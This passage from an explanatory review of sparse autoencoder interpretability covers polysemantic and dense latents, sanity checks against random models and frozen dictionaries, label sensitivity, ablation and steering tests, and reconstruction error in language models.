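No single label fits some latents because they have several meanings. PRISM, the method introduced in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus et al., 2025), therefore gives each unit five descriptions. It collects 1,000 passages from the top 1% by average activation, sorts them into five groups of similar passages, and has a language model describe each group. If the five descriptions are very different, the unit probably has several meanings. OpenAI researchers had labelled one unit in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, as possibly monosemantic, but PRISM's descriptions of it include quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

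However, that unit is a neuron, and PRISM works much worse on SAE latents. To test a description, Kopf and colleagues generate text that fits it and measure how often the unit is more active on this text than on unrelated text. Chance on this measure, called AUC, is 0.5. For neurons in GPT-2 XL, the best of the five descriptions averages 0.85, compared with 0.64 for an older method that writes only one.

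Taking the best of five descriptions is a considerable advantage, though. Even when the researchers shuffled descriptions between neurons, the best of five scored 0.65, the same as the average for all five real descriptions. For SAE latents, the best of five scored only 0.57 in GPT-2 Small and 0.54 in Gemma 2, an open model from Google. PRISM gives good reason to doubt some single-meaning labels for neurons, but it provides little evidence about how many latents have several meanings.

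Other latents seem incoherent only because the explainer (the person or language model that writes the label) looks at the wrong evidence. Bricken and colleagues describe a latent that fires mostly on "the" in mathematical text, but also on "special" and "this". These words have little in common except that they often come just before a mathematical noun phrase, which is what the latent promotes. A latent deep inside a larger model may be harder to understand this way, because it can affect the output only through many later steps.

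### Dense latents

Dense latents, which fire on more than 10% of tokens, are the most thoroughly studied group of apparently meaningless latents. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that dense latents made up less than 0.06% of each of their SAEs, but these latents fire so often that they contribute to a great many activations. The passages on which they fire seem to have nothing in common. Some researchers regarded them as a fault of training and tried to eliminate them with penalties.

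Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested this view on the smallest version of Gemma 2. They took an SAE from the model's last layer, removed every direction spanned by its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, the new SAE did learn dense ones. They got the same result with dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Dense latents therefore reflect something in the model's activations, though this experiment can't show whether it has a meaning.

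Sun and colleagues also found that dense latents tend to come in opposite pairs. A latent's activity can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that varies in both directions along a line. To measure this, they scored each latent $i$ against every other latent $j$:

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \cos(e_i, e_j)\,\cos(d_i, d_j)$$

Here $d_i$ is the latent's direction in the dictionary, as before, and $e_i$ is the direction the encoder uses to detect it. If two latents are exact opposites, both cosines are −1 and the score is 1. Most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. Identical latents would also score 1, but the researchers found no such duplicates. Each opposite pair represents one variable, so a label for only one of its latents describes half of that variable.

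They then sorted dense latents into six classes, using an automatic test for each:

| Class | What the latents track | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 in size |
| Context-binding | Whichever topic is current in a particular text | Steering shifts the topic as expected in over 75% of the cases where it changes |
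| Nullspace | Directions with almost no direct effect on the next token | Over 0.2 of the encoder direction lies in the ten weakest output directions |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 most promoted or most suppressed tokens share a first character |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | AUC above 0.75 for predicting when the latent fires |
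| PCA | The direction in which activations vary most | Cosine similarity with that direction above 0.75 |

Alphabet latents are easy to name once someone looks at their output. One of them fires on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it most affects begin with R. The last layer has 21 dense alphabet latents, a fifth of all its dense latents. The layer therefore has about 100 dense latents, and since each fires on at least a tenth of tokens, an average token must activate ten or more of them.

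Nullspace latents seem meaningless because the text they fire on has no obvious theme and the tokens they promote are mostly ones the model rarely saw in training. But removing one pair made the model's predictions more confident. The model rescales each activation by its size before choosing a token, so adding length in a direction that barely affects the choice shrinks the rest of the activation and makes the model less certain. When Sun and colleagues held the rescaling fixed, removing the pair had much less effect. An accurate label might be "lowers the model's confidence", which is simple but impossible to guess from the passages on which the latents fire.

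Context-binding latents are harder to put into words. One pair switched between facts about a casino and the search for a buyer in one text, and between healthcare and a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model toward one latent or the other and asked a language model which topic the continuation resembled. For the best pair, 81.5% of the changes went in the expected direction. This worked only when the language model was given examples from the same text. With examples from other texts, the share of unclear verdicts for the eleven strongest pairs rose from 2–5% to 53–80%. These latents may work rather like the word "it", which has a consistent job but refers to different things. Sun and colleagues could not rule out that the latents instead represent a general property too abstract to interpret.

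Sun and colleagues report explaining less than half of the dense latents. Even that share may be too high, because their tests can assign a latent to a class without showing what it does. Removing some nullspace latents had a negligible effect, and the "PCA" label only describes a latent's direction. Some of the remaining latents may be noisy mixtures of sparser features. Others may combine several real variables, since latents that are nearly always active together can reconstruct the same activations in many different combinations. Still, the study found specific functions for many latents that researchers had been inclined to discard.

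### Three explanations for a missing label

When nobody can label a latent, the explainer may be too weak, the SAE may have mixed several things together, or the latent may represent a concept unfamiliar to people. Each possibility leads to different predictions.

If the explainer is too weak, a better explainer or more evidence should produce a label that predicts the latent's activity on new text. This has happened several times. In one case, Bricken and colleagues found three latents for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. One fired mostly on letters and another on digits, but the third followed no obvious rule. Its strong response to "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces, helped them work out that it fires on base64 strings that contain ordinary text. This pattern can be described in a sentence, though no everyday word covers it.

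Automated explainers make similar mistakes. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) lists incorrect automated labels as a separate category, even among latents chosen for best predicting a dataset's answers. Kopf and colleagues found that smaller language models wrote poor or generic descriptions, and switched to a stronger model.

If the SAE mixed several things together in one latent, the passages that activate it should fall into groups that each have an accurate label, and a different dictionary should separate them. Bricken and colleagues saw this happen with a latent in a small dictionary that fired on every word whose first token was "P", which seemed a strange thing for the model to represent. Larger dictionaries replaced it with many latents for "P" in different contexts, each with its own effect on the output. Retraining is another check, because an accidental mixture is less likely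 to appear twice. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), latents that recurred across training runs had better labels on average, although many that appeared only once also scored well.

*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for separating the explainer's failures from the SAE's across a whole dictionary. Three explainers label each latent, three metrics score the labels, and experts inspect a small sample. A classifier then extends the experts' verdicts to the rest, 16,384 latents in the case study. Some of the tool's categories cover explainer failures, where a label misses a pattern in spelling or context. Others cover SAE failures, where a latent fires on unrelated passages or a pair of latents divides one concept arbitrarily. The latents in such a pair can look perfectly interpretable on their own, a problem that Ronge and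 colleagues also raise.

DECODE has no category for concepts foreign to people. An expert examining a latent that represents such a concept would see no coherent pattern in the passages and would probably label the latent "noisy activation".

To make a good case for a foreign concept, researchers would need a latent whose activity another program can predict on new text, which would confirm that there is a pattern. The latent should also have a specific effect on the model and reappear in other dictionaries. Capable people and explainers should still be unable to describe it after studying both its inputs and its effects. None of these studies put a latent through all of those tests.

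The most relevant evidence so far is mildly against the idea that language models can spot patterns too convoluted for people. Paulo and Belrose reasoned that a model might do this, but in their test people mostly did better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet at finding the odd passage out. They tested only 56 latents from a very small model, though, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is much weaker than today's models. The test also couldn't have distinguished noise from a concept foreign to both people and Claude.

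An unlabelled latent is therefore not yet evidence of an alien concept, because some latents would lack labels under all three explanations. The cases that researchers have resolved involved weak explainers or poorly separated latents. However, those cases are a biased sample, because researchers would not have been able to resolve a latent that represents an alien concept.

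## Does a good description show that the model uses the concept?

Researchers may underrate a latent because nobody has found the right label for it, but they may also wrongly take a convincing label as proof that the model uses the concept. A label summarizes the text on which a latent fires. A model's activations contain much information about that text, and later layers may leave much of it unused. So a latent could track mentions of coffee perfectly even if nothing the model writes depends on that latent.

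Researchers have tested how much a good label proves by applying the usual methods to untrained models and to dictionaries whose directions are partly random, where there is little or nothing to discover.

### Models that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the ordinary models with versions with no language ability. One version was the model before training. In others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, though one of these kept the original embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each input token.

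They also ran a control in which labelling should fail, using the trained model but giving every token a new random embedding each time it appeared. The word "coffee" then entered the model as a different list of numbers each time, so no latent could respond to it consistently.

A language model wrote labels for 100 randomly chosen latents from each SAE. It then read passages with some tokens marked and used the label to judge whether the latent fired on those tokens. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. Measures of reconstruction showed a similar pattern. The results held when the researchers varied the SAEs' width and sparsity or trained some of them on ten times as much text.

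The overlap isn't universal. Random versions of the smallest models scored relatively low, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference between trained and random versions of a one-layer model. In earlier work on chess, SAEs extracted much more structure from trained models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that text is unusual because its rare items tend to be meaningful. A word like "serendipitous" is rare and has a specific meaning, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork doesn't have to be rare.

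This points to how a random model could produce latents that are easy to label. Suppose the input to a layer is $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where $z$ is a sparse list of the things present in the text, the columns of $D$ are their directions, and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. Multiplying by any matrix $W$, including a random one, gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z + W\varepsilon.$$

The directions have changed but the sparse list $z$ has not, so an SAE may be able to find the new directions. Because real layers do more than multiply by a matrix, Heap and colleagues also passed artificial data through small random networks. The sparse structure seemed to survive, and the networks may have added to it. Heap and colleagues don't claim to know which effect explains the Pythia results.

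The latents found in random models fit this account. One fires on "papers" and another on "trainers". A third fires on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The labelling model described it as firing on nouns for people or entities with authority over something. That label is poor, but "papers" is a correct label for the first latent, even though the network only passes along which token appeared, as it would for any token.

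Heap and colleagues accept that one could reasonably say the SAE has faithfully described the random network, since passing tokens along is what the network does. But researchers study trained models to find out what the models have learned, and an average labelling score doesn't show whether the researchers have succeeded.

Heap and colleagues therefore call for measures of how abstract a latent is, and offer a preliminary one. For each latent, they take the passages on which it fires most strongly and work out the share $p_t$ of its total activity that falls on each distinct token $t$. They then calculate the entropy:

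$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t$$

A latent that fires only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, while one that divides its activity equally among eight tokens has an entropy of ln 8, or about 2.1. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers. In random models, it was generally lower and did not show the same rise. The control also had high entropy because its latents fired arbitrarily on many different tokens, so high entropy is informative only alongside a good label. Only the trained models had latents with both high entropy and good labels.

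Heap and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is crude. The latent that Bricken and colleagues found for "the" in mathematical text would have low entropy, even though its activation depends on the text being mathematical.

### A test with a known answer

Random models show that good labels can appear even when a model has learned nothing, but not whether SAEs find the right features in a model that has learned some. Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, created artificial activations from a list of their own. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation by adding up about 20 of them in varying amounts. They gave each SAE the correct width and L0, which nobody knows for a real model.

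In the simpler version, all 3,200 features were equally common. A feature counted as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features. The BatchTopK SAE recovered only 3, though it explained about 67% of the variance. JumpReLU and Matryoshka, which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, did about as badly.

In the more realistic version, some features were up to 20,000 times as common as others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

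Differences in how often features occur help explain the gap between the two percentages. With these settings, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, so an SAE can get much of the way to a good reconstruction by learning those and approximating the rest. The most common 43% account for almost 99%. Learning the remaining features therefore improves reconstruction very little, although a safety researcher might be looking for one of them.

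These figures may not apply directly to language models. The artificial features occur independently of each other, whereas real ones are correlated, though Korznikov and colleagues think correlations would only make the task harder. The artificial space is also more crowded, with 20 active features in 100 dimensions, while the researchers' main SAEs for a real model use about 160 latents in 2,304 dimensions. Better training may also help. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) describes changes that keep latents from becoming inactive, which substantially improved the recovery of known features by BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs.

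### Dictionaries with random parts

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues left the model alone and interfered with the SAE instead. They trained three restricted versions:

- The frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions throughout training. The encoder can still learn when to use each one.
- The frozen encoder keeps random weights, which largely determine the text to which each latent responds. Only the threshold for firing and the decoder can change.
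- The soft-frozen decoder starts with random directions and can adjust them, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

If the usual scores measured whether an SAE had learned the model's features, ordinary SAEs should beat all three restricted versions by a wide margin. On the middle layer of a Gemma 2 model, the best restricted version scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary SAE. It scored 0.69 for probing, compared with 0.72, and 0.73 for causal editing, compared with 0.72.

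The interpretability score measures how accurately GPT-4o-mini used a label to predict whether a latent fired on a passage, so guessing would give 0.5. Probing measures how well a single latent predicts a concept, such as the sentiment of a review. Causal editing replaces some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". Ideally, the model then places Paris in Japan but still says that its people speak French. The editing score averages how well the edit changes the intended fact and how well it leaves other facts alone.

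These headline comparisons use whichever restricted version did best on each measure. The separate results for BatchTopK are more varied:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Probing with five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
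| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No restricted version matches the ordinary SAE on every test. The frozen decoder comes closest on probing, but its editing score of 0.55 is poor. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would get no credit for changing the intended fact and nearly full credit for leaving the other facts alone.

On Llama 3, one frozen decoder explained none of the variance and did no better than chance at probing, yet it scored 0.485 for editing, while the ordinary SAE scored only 0.527. These close scores mainly show that none of the dictionaries edited the model well.

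The soft-frozen decoder did as well as the ordinary SAE at editing, but calling it random would be misleading. A direction at the limit of what the rule permits has the form

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u,$$

where $r$ is the random starting direction and $u$ is any direction perpendicular to it. The SAE is free to choose $u$. In 2,304 dimensions, a random starting direction is almost perpendicular to any particular model feature, so a latent can reach a cosine similarity of roughly 0.6 with that feature.

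Several latents together can align with a feature more closely than any one of them does. Suppose ten equally active latents are each as closely aligned with the same feature as the rule allows. The parts that point toward the feature add up to 6, while the random parts mostly cancel out and have a combined length of about 2.5. The sum therefore has a cosine similarity of about 0.92 with the feature.

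Korznikov and colleagues show that a single soft-frozen latent has practically no chance of lining up closely with an arbitrary feature. This is a problem for anyone who labels and steers latents one at a time, but it doesn't show that the dictionary as a whole has learned nothing. However, tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 reduced the editing score only from 0.73 to 0.68, so the score is not very sensitive to how much the directions can learn.

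Korznikov and colleagues' claim that their baselines "match" ordinary SAEs is also a bit strong. Across two models and three layers, ordinary SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for probing and 20 of 30 for editing, with only three training runs each. The safer conclusion is that a high score alone doesn't show that a dictionary has found the model's features. Korznikov and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and describe their results as a criticism of current evaluations rather than a verdict on SAEs.

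A latent's label depends on when the latent fires, which the encoder determines. With a soft-frozen decoder, the encoder was free to learn, and the labels were nearly as good as usual. Only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7 when the encoder was frozen. A latent can therefore have a good label even if its direction is mostly random. Steering with that latent adds its direction, so the label may be little help in understanding what is being added.

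Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three restricted versions for every new SAE design and examining the gap on each measure separately. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes a similar comparison outside language, with 18 frozen-decoder SAEs alongside 90 ordinary ones.

### Latents that miss their own concept

Even when a latent and its label are sound, the latent may fire on only some of the cases the label describes, and the usual labelling procedure can miss this. Someone who relies on a latent to detect harmful requests needs to know how many it misses.

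In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) estimated a latent's sensitivity without using labels. They collected 15 short passages that activated the latent and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten new ones like them. Their estimate is the share of the new passages on which the latent fires. In early trials, adding an automatically generated label to the instructions made the new passages less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some labels were too general.

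They applied the test to a public SAE for Gemma 2 with about a million latents. Most latents did well. But 82 (6%) of the 1,347 latents with interpretability scores of at least 0.9 fired on at most half of the new passages, and 23 fired on at most a fifth.

GPT-4.1-mini might have written bad imitations, so human raters compared the passages that had failed to activate a latent with real examples, without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of the passages that did activate the latent.

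Average sensitivity was lower in wider dictionaries, falling from 0.92–0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 for those with a million. Tian and colleagues found the same decline in seven SAE designs. One known cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption, in which a general latent does not activate on an input it should cover because a more specific latent activates instead.

These averages cover only part of each dictionary. Tian and colleagues left out latents that fired too rarely and those that often stopped firing when the surrounding passage was shortened. This removed 79% of the latents they sampled from the widest SAEs. The remaining latents fire more often and are probably simpler, so we can learn little from these results about latents that are rare or depend on a long context.

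Low sensitivity also has two possible explanations. The latent may have arbitrary gaps, or it may track a finer distinction that neither the raters nor GPT-4.1-mini detected, in which case the label would be too broad. Tian and colleagues' test can't distinguish between these explanations, but either would make the latent an unreliable detector of the concept in its label.

Automated labels are sometimes too broad. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a latent that Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring SAEs, labelled as web development instructions. Texts written to fit that label never activated the latent, but texts written to fit a narrower label, which mentioned the programming language Dart, activated it strongly. The example comes from researchers promoting their own labelling method, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur.

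### Coffee, coffins and tennis

In their replication on Llama 3.1, Ronge and colleagues compared labels with both activation and steering. Their SAEs covered all 32 layers, with about 32,000 latents per layer, and OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the labels.

They began with a latent in layer 18 labelled as mentions of coffee and related terms. It fired on "coffee" and "espresso", and on coffee terms in German and Japanese translations of the same passage. They wrote a series of sentences increasingly relevant to coffee, and its activity rose with each one. Raising its value changed the model's stated favorite drink from a margarita to coffee, and lowering it removed coffee from a sentence about Swedish breakfasts. More abstract latents, such as one for regret and sadness, also passed both kinds of test, measuring when a latent fires and how changing its value affects the output.

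Another latent, in layer 29, was labeled "references to coffee", but it fired on the letters "coff" and therefore on "coffin". Ronge and colleagues gave the model a sentence about a funeral at which five people lowered something. The unsteered model wrote about a coffin, but when they turned the latent far down, the model wrote "casket" instead. The model could still write about the same object, so the latent seems to have affected a string of letters and not the concept. Its activations and steering effect were consistent, and only the label was wrong.

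Some labels left out the context a latent needed to fire. A latent labelled as references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee, fired on words after "cup of" or "drank", including "poison", but not on "coffee" alone.

Ronge and colleagues tested whether the labels of five latents in layer 18, all related to coffee, captured real differences between the latents. They chose ten terms to suit each label. If the labels captured real differences, each latent should have been the most active of the five on the terms chosen for its label, but only two were.

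Steering also gave unexpected results. The model normally named baseball as its favorite sport. With a tennis latent turned up slightly, it named soccer, and it named tennis only at a stronger setting. A latent for the effects of coffee on health made the model choose coffee at one strength and hot tea at a slightly higher one. A latent labelled as pigeons and airborne topics made the model name the American robin as an example of a bird at all three strengths tested.

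These cases are selected examples, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate. Ronge and colleagues argue that a few easily found failures already matter for safety-critical uses, which is fair if someone proposes to rely on labels without checking them. The steering examples are weaker evidence because each shows a short continuation sampled with a fixed random seed, and almost any small change to a model can change a sampled continuation. The digression about soccer might not recur with another seed.

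### What causal tests add

If a label predicts a latent's activity on new text, the activity follows a pattern that the label roughly describes. This is enough for some purposes, such as searching a large collection of text for a topic. But accurate prediction doesn't show that training produced the pattern, that the latent fires whenever the concept is present, or that the model uses the latent.

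Freiesleben's two conditions, coactivation and functional role, show what is missing. A sensitivity test addresses coactivation because it begins with new instances of the concept, but testing functional role requires an intervention. Ronge and colleagues recommend shifting attention from what a latent represents to what manipulating it does. They cite a footnote by Templeton and colleagues, who found that a latent's level of activity predicted the effect of removing it much less accurately than an estimate based on its influence on the output.

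The basic intervention is ablation, which means removing the latent. Replacing an activation with an SAE's reconstruction already alters the model somewhat. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) therefore compares each ablated run with a run that uses the unedited reconstruction, not with the original model, so any difference is due to the latent.

The effect of ablating a latent should also be compared with the effect of ablating other latents. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) makes this comparison using a probe, a simple classifier that reads information from a model's activations. Removing 16 latents that ranked highly for both the probe and the model itself flipped 13% of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing 16 that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing 16 random ones flipped 1%. So the model's answers can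 depend considerably more on some latents than on others that also contain the relevant information.

The effect should also be specific. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) tests GPT-2 latents for people's names on a task where the model must complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Removing one of these latents weakened the model's preference for the right answer when that answer was the latent's name, and had almost no effect on other prompts. This is good evidence that the model uses the latent for something close to its label. Yet with fifteen such latents removed at once, the model still answered 98% of the prompts correctly, so it evidently had other ways of getting the answer.

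A small effect from ablation doesn't prove that a latent is unimportant. *Many Are My Names* (2026) gives two reasons. Several latents may share one representation, so ablating one leaves the others in place. The model may also recover the same information from another token. The paper's preferred test is to steer each latent both up and down and accept an effect only if it appears consistently across settings, with and without random sampling. Ronge and colleagues' tennis example would be more convincing if it had passed such a test.

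Steering can exaggerate a latent's role. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) cites earlier work on a related technique, replacing part of an activation with values from another input. This can activate dormant pathways in the model instead of restoring its usual computation. A null result can also be misleading. In a toy model in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), steering seemed to have no effect because the matched latent pointed in the opposite direction from the feature.

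The best evidence that a model uses a concept would combine these tests. The latent should fire on new instances of the concept. Removing it should impair behavior that involves the concept more than removing comparable latents does, and should leave other behavior mostly intact. Increasing and decreasing the latent's activation should move the concept-related behavior in opposite directions.

Researchers can remove a latent or steer with it without having a label for it. A label lets them predict which outputs will change, but that prediction can be wrong.

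## What is in the part that the dictionary fails to reconstruct?

Labelling, ablation and steering all examine latents that an SAE has learned, so they don't show what it has missed. The dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance, so they may have missed as much as 35%. Researchers call the missing part reconstruction error, or "dark matter". If a language model uses concepts that people don't have, one might expect to find them there.

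### Three measures of the error

For a single activation, the error is a vector, the difference between the activation and its reconstruction:

$$e = x - \hat{x}$$

The reconstruction error is a vector, so researchers can add it back to the model, search it for patterns, or train another SAE on it.

The second measure is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), or one minus the explained variance:

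$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over activations, and $\bar{x}$ is the average activation.

The third measure is the loss in performance. Researchers put the reconstruction in place of the activation, let the later layers continue from it, and see how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next token. The raw increase in loss is hard to interpret, so they often compare it with the damage from setting the activation to zero:

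$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{SAE}} - L_{\text{model}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

This score depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose the model's loss is 2.0 with the original activation, 2.2 with the SAE's reconstruction, and 12 with zeros in its place. The SAE then recovers 98% of the loss. Some researchers replace the activation with its average instead of zeros. If that gives a loss of 4, the same SAE recovers only 90%.

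Measures of variance and performance can give conflicting results even with a fixed baseline, because later layers are more sensitive to some directions than others. For example, suppose an activation has two independent parts, one with 99% of the variance and the other with 1%, and later layers use only the smaller part. An SAE that reconstructs only the larger part has an FVU of 1% but loses everything the later layers use, while one that reconstructs only the smaller part has an FVU of 99% and does no harm. Real cases are less extreme, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites published examples in which the directions with the most variance are not the ones with the most effect.

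Errors of the same size can also harm a model's predictions by different amounts. Engels and colleagues recount a 2024 finding by Wes Gurnee that SAE reconstructions do more harm than random changes of equal size. Later work found no such gap when the random changes pointed along the difference between two real activations. The extra harm therefore doesn't show that SAE errors are uniquely destructive. Changes in arbitrary directions may simply do less harm than changes that resemble real differences between texts.

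Averages hide some of this variation. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) leaves extremes out of its averages because a few unusually long activations in each layer could dominate the results.

### A floor that width does not remove

The most obvious remedy for a large error is a larger dictionary. In 2024, Gao and colleagues trained many TopK SAEs on GPT-4 and fitted a formula for the unexplained variance, given $n$ latents of which $k$ are active:

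$$L(n,k) = A(k)\,n^{-\alpha(k)} + B(k)$$

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second is a floor that depends only on the number of active latents. Their fit gives

$$\alpha(k) = 0.017 + 0.042\ln k, \qquad B(k) = e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}.$$

With 128 active latents, the floor is about 18% of the variance. The formula predicts that a dictionary of 131,072 latents leaves 34% of the variance unexplained, one ten times as wide leaves 27%, and one a hundred times as wide leaves 23%. Each tenfold increase in width removes about 40% of the unexplained variance above the floor but doesn't lower the floor itself. Allowing more active latents lowers the floor slowly, from 20% with 32 to 16% with 512.

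Gao and colleagues were at first unsure whether reconstruction error should have a floor, but including one improved the fit substantially. They suggested that activations might contain other kinds of structure or, in the extreme case, unstructured noise, which a dictionary can hardly compress.

The floor is still an extrapolation from the widths tested. It can't hold at every width, since an SAE with a direction for every possible activation would have no error. Estimating a floor also requires SAEs of at least three widths. Zaher and colleagues studied 844 public SAEs covering all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models, but had enough widths to fit a floor at only six layers.

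Gao and colleagues also measured how much the error worsened GPT-4's predictions. When they replaced the activation with the reconstruction from their 16-million-latent SAE, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to a baseline that replaces the activation with zeros. They preferred the compute comparison because zeros raise the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction gets a high score against that baseline.

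A language model's loss falls slowly as its training compute grows, so a small increase in loss can correspond to a large difference in compute. The 10% figure therefore doesn't mean that the SAE missed 90% of GPT-4's features. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* says that a full map of a leading model's concepts might need billions or trillions of features.

### How much of the error is predictable?

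Engels and colleagues studied the reconstruction error of 329 public SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1. They collected about 247,000 activations, fitted predictors of this error on 150,000 of them, and tested the predictors on the rest.

A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activation's entries, explained between 70% and 95% of the variation in the error's squared length. Except in the first few layers, it predicted the squared length much better than the token present, the activation's length, the number of active latents or the model's loss did.

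Ordinary missing features would produce this result. Suppose the SAE has missed some features whose directions $y_i$ have length one and are perpendicular to each other and to everything the SAE has learned. Suppose also that each feature is either absent or present at a fixed strength $s_i$. The squared length of the error is then the sum of $s_i^2$ over the features present. A probe with weights $a = \sum_i s_i y_i$ gives

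$$a \cdot x = \sum_{i\ \text{present}} s_i^2 = \lVert e \rVert^2,$$

which is an exact prediction. Real features vary in strength and overlap a little, so the prediction would be less than perfect. Still, the inference doesn't run as well in reverse, because a probe could also do well by recognizing the kinds of text on which an SAE performs badly, whatever the reason.

Next, Engels and colleagues tried to predict each whole error vector from its activation with a linear map. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance. If it had only been correcting reconstructions that were too short, the predicted error would have pointed in nearly the same direction as the activation, but the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.5.

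They then asked how much of the activation remained unexplained after adding the predicted error to the reconstruction:

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = 1 - R^2\big(x,\; \hat{x} + Mx\big)$$

Here $R^2$ is the share of the activation's variance that the sum explains. If an SAE leaves 25% of the variance unexplained and the map predicts half of that, the nonlinear part is 12.5% of the variance.

In the middle layers they examined most closely, this nonlinear part stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew wider at a fixed L0. The predictable part shrank. The table continues the illustration with two wider dictionaries:

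| Dictionary | Unexplained variance | Linearly predictable part | Nonlinear part | Share of the error that is predictable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 25% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 50% |
| Wider | 20% | 7.5% | 12.5% | 38% |
| Widest | 16% | 3.5% | 12.5% | 22% |

The same pattern appeared on individual tokens, where wider and narrower SAEs mostly reconstructed the same tokens poorly. In some other layers, the nonlinear part fell somewhat as width increased, though few SAEs were available for those layers. It also fell when more latents could be active.

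To see whether the two parts differ in kind, Engels and colleagues took an SAE whose error divided about equally between them and trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of that part's variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the other SAE. Latents from the nonlinear part also scored about five percentage points lower for interpretability, averaged over 1,000 latents from each SAE. Both differences are modest, and the latents from the nonlinear part were still fairly interpretable.

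The nonlinear part also affects the model's predictions. When the researchers added either part back to the reconstruction, the predictions improved roughly in proportion to that part's size.

### What "nonlinear" leaves open

Engels and colleagues explain their results by dividing the error into three sources: features the SAE hasn't learned, a dense component that no small set of directions can represent, and mistakes the SAE introduces when reconstructing features it has learned. They suggest that the linear map recovers most of the first two, so the nonlinear part would come mostly from the third.

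They tested this with artificial activations whose contents they knew. They used an SAE's reconstructions as the activations, hid some of the latents to imitate unlearned features, and added noise in two places to imitate the other sources. Their estimates correlated with the true amounts at 0.98 for the dense component and 0.90 for the SAE's mistakes.

The method failed a harder test. The test used noiseless activations built from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions, with some of the directions hidden. The linear map should have recovered the hidden features, but it left a substantial amount unexplained, especially when about half of the features were missing. On these data, the method would have reported nonlinear error even though every missing feature was an ordinary direction. Engels and colleagues reasonably reply that random directions are known to imitate real activations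 poorly, but nobody knows how closely SAE reconstructions imitate real activations.

Some of the "nonlinear error" could be features that a better dictionary would learn, because the term means only that one linear map failed to predict the error. Superposition can cause this failure even when the features are ordinary directions. Shi and colleagues discuss two rare features that share one dimension, for example with one pushing the activation up and the other pushing it down. If the features are rare enough, a decoder that sets negative values to zero can recover both almost perfectly. The best linear decoder leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained, because whenever one feature is present, it also predicts a negative amount of the other.

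### Training on one kind of text

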